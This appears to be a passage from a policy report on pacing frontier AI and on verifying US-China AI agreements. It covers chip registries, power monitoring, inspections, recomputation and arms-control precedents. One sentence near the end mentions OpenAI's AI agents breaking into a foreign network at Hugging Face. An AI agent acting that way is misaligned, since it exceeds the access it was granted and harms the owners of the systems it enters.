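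Anthropic's pause looks more like an attempt to lead. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later models for 14 days, except in safety work, and moved dozens of engineers from capability research to safety and security. But smaller experiments continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Rivals that wanted to reciprocate would have to do so before January without knowing what happens afterwards.

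By early December no rival had publicly matched the delay. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposal. Those releases came before Anthropic's announcement, and Google must have trained the models even earlier, so the releases are weak evidence of how it will respond.

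Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. His second essay asks Congress to let regulators block dangerous training and to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure that everyone complied, so he had evidently concluded that the companies could not hold one another to restraint on their own.

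Anthropic has also delayed releases, and many employees at both companies reportedly think their strongest internal models are too dangerous to release. Holding back a model protects the public from it but also hides it from competitors for longer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that secrecy makes pacing harder unless an outside evaluator reports what the company has built.

Competition for recruits can also push companies toward good practices. Amodei tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's good practices attracted them, and says those companies then take an interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this works but objects that Anthropic's own pursuit of superintelligence also pushes others to race.

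### Is a joint slowdown legal?

A joint slowdown may break antitrust law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which reduces the value of what subscribers buy. They rely largely on the public replies to the essay on the day it appeared. According to Huamani, they do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

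The complaint concerns the same conduct that the models require. Companies can sustain restraint if each announces what it will do, sees what the others do and responds, but a court could see an announcement followed by matching replies as an agreement. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that some American competition specialists share the concern. By November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was advising companies on how to reduce the risk. Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between companies or at least permit them, with a limited exemption from antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

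Suspicion of safety pacts is reasonable, because they can bring rivals the same private gain as a cartel. In Tullock's contest model, two rivals that both halve their spending have the same odds of winning as before and keep the money they save. The terms of a pact are better evidence of its purpose than its signatories' motives. A pact would work poorly as a cartel if it limited only dangerous capabilities, left companies free to compete on price and let outsiders publish what they found.

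Critics also say that pacing would protect the leading companies from newcomers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small developers cannot. This objection is weaker if the plan applies only to frontier companies, as Diario TI describes it, but it still holds for a start-up close to the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, adds that Amodei does not say who would restrain the regulator.

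Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on the kind of limit. If every company may improve by the same amount each year, the leader stays ahead indefinitely. If nobody may pass a given capability until safety catches up, the followers can close the gap while the leader waits. In the pacing strategy in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the follower likewise races until it catches up with the leader. Amodei's capability thresholds and OpenAI's shared limits are closer to this second kind of limit, so they would probably reduce the leaders' advantage, though they might still keep out newcomers who could not afford the tests.

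### Slowing alone

A company or country can also slow down without waiting for its rivals to agree, which avoids the antitrust problem. The usual objection, that a rival would take the lead, is weaker for the United States if an estimate ChinaTalk published in December 2026 is right. Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow. By this estimate, Chinese companies cut the potential American lead by about half by imitating models, buying older training data cheaply and learning which methods work. If American companies slowed down, their followers would have less to copy and would slow down somewhat too.

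The estimate combines two calculations. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by about seven months on average, judged by public release dates. The Institute for Progress estimated that the leading American companies have 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The two results are close, which is encouraging, but this is not independent proof because evidence on distillation is scarce. ChinaTalk adds that American companies often delay releasing their best models, which may add two months to the real gap.

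How much of the American lead a slowdown would use up depends on its form. ChinaTalk expects a limit on compute to shrink the American lead without erasing it, since each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, the 13 months come to about three months per doubling. An American company that gave up half its compute would then lose about three months, not half its lead. Holding finished models back for six months would shrink the lead even less, because Chinese companies would go six months without new models to learn from, but American companies' internal capabilities would keep growing.

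The argument has limits. A follower can still copy everything that already exists, so if American development stopped altogether, Chinese companies would catch up. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, Chinese developers depend less on American models than they did, and an American slowdown would hold them back less. China also seems closest to the United States in programming, which matters most for automating AI research.

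A single company has much less room to slow down than a country. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, but half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. Whoever slows alone can use up that lead only once. When the follower catches up, both sides face the same incentives as before, and the time gained helps only if safety has advanced or the two sides can monitor each other better.

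### The threat of sabotage

The threat of a race does not deter a rival that would rather race, so some writers propose a harsher punishment. Fudenberg and Koh cite Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2026), who outline how the United States and China might enforce an agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

The threat of sabotage could lead the firms in the worked example to pace instead of race. At a risk of 0.05, joint racing was worth 6.7 and joint pacing 5, so the firms raced. If racing also brought a 5 percent yearly rate of sabotage that destroyed all future profits, its value would fall to 5, and any higher rate would make pacing the better choice. Milder sabotage would have to be more likely to have the same effect.

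Governments that use sabotage to enforce restraint still need to detect breaches, and their mistakes do far more harm. A country that wrongly suspects secret training may bomb a data centre that serves hospitals and banks. The threat may not be credible, because a government that carries it out invites retaliation, possibly by a nuclear power. The threat also encourages each side to hide or scatter its computers, which lengthens the detection lag that makes restraint difficult. In the RAND model described earlier, the fear of a first strike made the rivalry worse. Sabotage might still deter a government from an open bid for dominance, but companies cannot lawfully use it, and it is a poor way to enforce a speed limit, because breaches are small, gradual and easy to dispute.

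## Verification: what can be checked, and what checking costs

Verification means using evidence, rather than trust, to check that a party does what it agreed to do. Rivals who distrust each other need it because a party can gain by breaking a truce if the violation goes undetected for long. Transparency provides weaker assurance. When Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models, readers learn more about those risks, but they mostly have to take the company's word. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make misunderstandings between rivals less likely. A hotline lets one government explain an accident to another, but it does not help the other check whether the explanation is true.

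### What a breach would leave behind

An AI agreement could limit several things, and a breach of each limit would leave different evidence.

| Limit on | Evidence of a breach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips missing from their declared place; factory records showing more chips than owners declare | Chips sold before the agreement, or smuggled |
| Data centres | Construction, heat, electricity use, orders for equipment | Small sites, and sites inside other buildings |
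| Training runs | Months of heavy chip use, logs, traffic between servers | Permitted work looks much the same from outside |
| Capabilities | The model's results on tests | Inspectors can test only models they know about |
| Release | The product itself, which anyone can try | Secret use inside a company or an army |

Limits on what AI models can do address the danger most directly, but violations of them leave the least physical evidence. Limits on chips are easier to check, but the number of chips a country owns is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are.

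Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, examine how states could check activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Each party first declares its chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
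- Nobody has a large hidden collection of chips.

A cheat will choose the route that inspectors check worst. If inspectors would discover 90 percent of secret work in known data centres but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, the cheat will build a hidden one, and inspectors will have only a 20 percent chance of finding it.

### Registering chips

A chip registry starts at the factory, because only a few companies make advanced chips. The makers report each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners report every sale, move and disposal. Inspectors then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. If a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If the country has moved only 1,000, the chance falls to 26 percent.

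*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Inspectors could begin tracking chips immediately. Similar checks already exist for exports, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres and audits of how exporters vet their customers as relatively established.

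Chips already in use are the main gap in verification. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of them after the fact, but the owner of a smuggled chip would have to admit to buying it. If the estimate of about a million restricted Nvidia chips in China is roughly right, a new registry could be missing a very large number of chips from the start.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot reply to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, in less than 17 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 3 milliseconds must be nearby. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and a smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small device in Singapore to reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs better protection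 against tampering than current chips have.

### Satellites and power readings

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a site with 100,000 chips draws 150 megawatts. But the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3 would draw only about 3 megawatts, roughly as much as 2,500 American homes, and could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

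For this reason Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods. A state could also build data centers underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or visual surveillance would reveal a site on the seabed. The state would need to hire one of the few companies with experience of building there, and the company's staff might reveal the project.

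Inspectors can use power sensors inside a known data centre to check whether its chips are doing more than the owner admits. They calculate how much computing the declared work should need, estimate from the power readings how much the chips actually did, and compare the two. They also look for declared work that runs suspiciously slowly, which may mean some of the chips are being used for something else.

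The readings are imprecise. If the error is 5 percent, a data centre with 100,000 chips could have unnoticed work running on 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Nobody can yet model AI work accurately enough to make the estimates reliable when a state is trying to distort them.

### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors can visit data centres and AI companies without any new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading companies. The inspectors could read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, and they could question employees. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes.

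*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The labour is affordable, since 4,000 inspectors at $200,000 each would cost $800 million a year, about 0.1 percent of what the four largest American cloud and internet firms plan to invest in 2026.

A bigger problem is how little inspectors can see at a data centre. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which distinguishes power-station fuel from bomb material. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical trace that would tell them apart. Data centre inspectors therefore depend on logs, which the company could falsify, and on what people tell them.

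Staff are a useful source of information about breaches, because training a leading model takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 percent, compared with 18 percent for a team of 20. The real chances are not independent, since a government can choose loyal staff and watch them all. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation may reduce the number of people a secret project needs. Inspectors would then have fewer potential informants as AI became more dangerous.

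### Devices that record or limit chip use

A device on the network cables can record the data that passes between servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record the time and a fingerprint, a short code computed from the data, for everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. They could later ask the owner to show that the declared work produces the same fingerprints. The scheme does not cover undeclared sites.

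More ambitious designs attach a secure processor to each AI chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could develop and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues, however, write that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip, and that checking with small margins of error could require making and installing millions of devices, one per chip.

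Some devices would limit chips as well as record what they do. For example, a chip could slow down unless it regularly receives a signed permission. Another method would let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes little data, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. This speed limit is easier to police than the content of the computation, and Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor changes to existing technology.

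A permission system gives power to whoever issues the permissions. A government that could switch off its rival's chips might do so in a trade dispute or a war. Requiring approval from several parties reduces this risk, though it also lets one party block action against a real breach.

Using security features built into the chips would avoid the need for extra devices, but such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had passed a demanding certification. Fixing a hardware flaw usually means replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

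### Recomputing samples of declared work

Inspectors can also repeat part of a computation and see whether they get the same result:

1. The developer records its code, its data and the state of the model at regular intervals during training.
2. The inspectors choose some segments at random.
3. They run those segments again from the recorded starting states.
4. They compare their results with the developer's records.

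Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 100 of them to hide another use of the chips. Inspectors who repeat 30 segments chosen at random have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one falsified segment, using about 3 percent of the run's compute.

*Hawkeye* (2026) explains that an honest computation may not give exactly the same result when repeated, because hardware and software handle rounding differently and the small differences add up. Inspectors therefore have to accept results that are close enough, which gives a cheat room to invent results within that margin. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an open problem.

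Inspectors can check declared work by rerunning it, but the developer will not want to hand over its code and model. The proposed solution is a small computing centre that both sides trust. The inspectors provide and run the machines, while the inspected side controls the doors and cables and allows little more than a verdict to leave. No such centre exists for this purpose, and rerunning declared work cannot reveal work that the developer never declared.

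### How likely detection has to be

A check does not have to catch every breach to deter cheating. Suppose an undetected breach brings a gain of 30, and a party that is caught ends up 60 worse off than if it had complied. If the chance of detection is p, the breach is worth on average

30(1 − p) − 60p = 30 − 90p

Cheating has a negative expected payoff when the chance of detection is greater than the gain from cheating undetected divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from being caught. If the loss is twice the gain, the chance of detection must exceed one third.

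| Gain if undetected | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 270 | 10% |
| 30 | 60 | 33% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 6,000 | 60 | 99% |

Weak checks can deter cheating when they are repeated or combined. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of noticing a breach each month, they have a 34 percent chance of noticing it within eight months, which is just enough to deter the cheat in the second row. A breach that takes only six months has a 26 percent chance of detection, so it is still worth attempting. Two independent checks that each catch 20 percent of breaches together catch 36 percent, provided they cover the same route.

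When cheating is rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose one site in a hundred is cheating, and a test flags 90 percent of cheating sites but also 5 percent of honest ones. Only about 15 percent of the flagged sites are then cheating. A party that ended the agreement at the first alarm would usually be punishing an honest rival. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to doubtful evidence in steps, starting with a request for an explanation and moving on to closer inspection, a temporary halt at the site and partial penalties.

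The calculation assumes that the others can still punish the cheat when they detect it. If a secret project gives the cheat a permanent advantage before anyone notices, they can no longer impose the loss of 60. The cheat then gains 30 whether or not it is eventually caught, so it is not deterred even if detection is certain. Heavier penalties do not help, because nobody can impose them.

The relevant p is therefore the chance of detecting a breach before the gain from it becomes permanent. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of breaches but only a quarter of those in time, p is 22.5 percent. How much verification can achieve depends largely on whether a short lead in AI could become permanent, which is disputed.

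One response is to check an earlier stage. Nuclear inspectors look for missing uranium so that they can raise the alarm before anyone makes a bomb from it. Similarly, a rival that had to collect chips and build a hidden data centre would give more warning than one that only had to run a better algorithm on chips it already owned. Limits on research might cover the second case, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. But research on algorithms could be hard to detect, because a few people can do it and algorithms take up almost no space.

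### When checking reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why states often fail to agree on limits that would save both of them money. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but the same information can help a rival attack it. For example, inspectors who see where a state keeps its missiles can tell their own government where to aim. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

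With invented numbers, suppose an agreement is worth 20 to each side and works only if the chance of detection is above one third.

| Access | Chance of detection | Cost of the secrets revealed, weapon A | Cost of the secrets revealed, weapon B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Visits to declared sites | 40% | 8 | 25 |
| Free access to records and staff | 90% | 30 | 60 |

The two sides can agree to limit weapon A, because visits detect enough and cost only 8. They cannot agree to limit weapon B, because satellite images detect too little and visits cost more than the agreement is worth. Both sides would be better off limiting weapon B if they could trust each other, but no level of inspection makes that agreement possible.

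### Missiles and germs

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors visited bases, watched missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post at the gate of one missile factory in each country.

The total ban made verification easier because a single missile was proof of a breach, so inspectors did not need an exact count. Protecting the missiles' secrets also mattered less because both sides were scrapping them. Verification was harder at the Soviet factory in Votkinsk, which still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one. The Americans X-rayed part of the canisters that left the plant, which showed them what type of missile was inside without revealing its full design.

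Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge, and neither side still had the right under the treaty to carry out inspections that could have settled the dispute.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret bioweapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed infected meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992.

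States negotiated over inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that visits would expose secrets of its biological defences and drug companies without catching cheats, because laboratories use much the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons. This is almost exactly the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, since visits brief enough to protect the secrets would have proved little.

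### Which side AI falls on

Like missiles, chips and large data centres are physical, expensive and countable, and few companies make them. A list of their locations reveals little about how a company trains its models. It could help an enemy choose targets for sabotage, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

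Checking what chips compute resembles verifying a ban on biological weapons, because the same equipment can do permitted and forbidden work. The evidence that would settle doubts, such as training code or the model itself, is also what a rival would most like to steal. An agreement to cap the number of chips might be verifiable within a few years, but limits on what companies may train or how capable a model may become would be much harder to verify without new technology or very intrusive inspection.

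AI Frontiers argues that intrusive inspection would sacrifice less secrecy than it seems, because the secrets leak anyway through staff, published research and foreign spying. The article also compares AI inspection with the inspections in which Russia and the United States counted warheads at each other's bases. That comparison is weaker because the inspected side could cover its warheads, so inspectors counted them without seeing how they worked. Inspectors who read a company's code would see how its models work.

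If secrets leaked as freely as AI Frontiers suggests, it would be hard to explain the American lead of roughly six months without attributing almost all of it to chips. Open laboratories would also help China catch up, while the United States would learn less that it did not already know. President Trump gave this reason in September 2026, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China would probably object more to a chip registry, which could expose its smuggled supplies.

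The trade-off would ease if a machine could check a model and report only whether it passed. Chips from Nvidia and others already offer a version of this, called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic. But both sides would have to trust the chip, and a government would hesitate to trust one that its rival had designed.

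### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China did not agree to any inspections in 2026. Their September summit produced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, which are confidence-building measures. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. The two countries also planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

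On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. Exchanging advice on tests would help both sides, but would not let either confirm that the other had run them.

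Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

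Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. The two governments also have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much a human must do. Even with inspectors, a breach would be very hard to prove, because an officer who approves every target a computer suggests, taking two seconds or less each time, is formally in control, and the software would be identical without him.

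The agreement does not restrict the race. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. Three days before the meeting, his government had published its 12 million TPP limit for data centres abroad. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of moderate regulation that the two countries would work on together, but gave no details. The leaders also agreed to write an action plan for a stable strategic relationship, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

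### Do small steps lead to verification?

Supporters of small steps argue that rivals must learn to cooperate before they can inspect each other. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for sharing AI testing methods, since a breakthrough in safety could come from either country and China has years of experience with compulsory registration and testing of models. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using checks on exported chips as a trial for later treaties. Governments would learn which methods work while enforcing existing rules.

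The Cold War offers some support. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres for reducing nuclear risk, which then carried the notices that the INF treaty required. According to War on the Rocks, the governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013.

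Inspections under the INF Treaty became possible when Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted foreign inspectors, which earlier Soviet governments had refused for decades. The US-Soviet hotline, set up 24 years before the treaty, did not bring the inspections about. Small steps like the hotline may have made the treaty easier to run once both sides wanted it.

The opposing view is that small steps can end up replacing verification. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Leaders can announce progress on AI without admitting any inspectors, which relieves some of the pressure on them to do more. The steps are also easy to undo. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures.

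Delay is a particular problem in AI because inspectors need equipment that does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they studied need years of research, and that work on secure devices, trusted computing centres and chip tracking must start early. Meanwhile, companies install more unregistered chips every month. Governments could use talks to prepare for verification by funding this research and agreeing on a way to count chips. Talks limited to principles would leave both governments no better able to check each other.

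The incident channel could also give each government some evidence of whether the other admits embarrassing facts promptly. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into a foreign network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, American investigators could compare their findings with Beijing's report. Chinese investigators could do the same after an American incident. Each government could check only the incidents that it was able to discover for itself.
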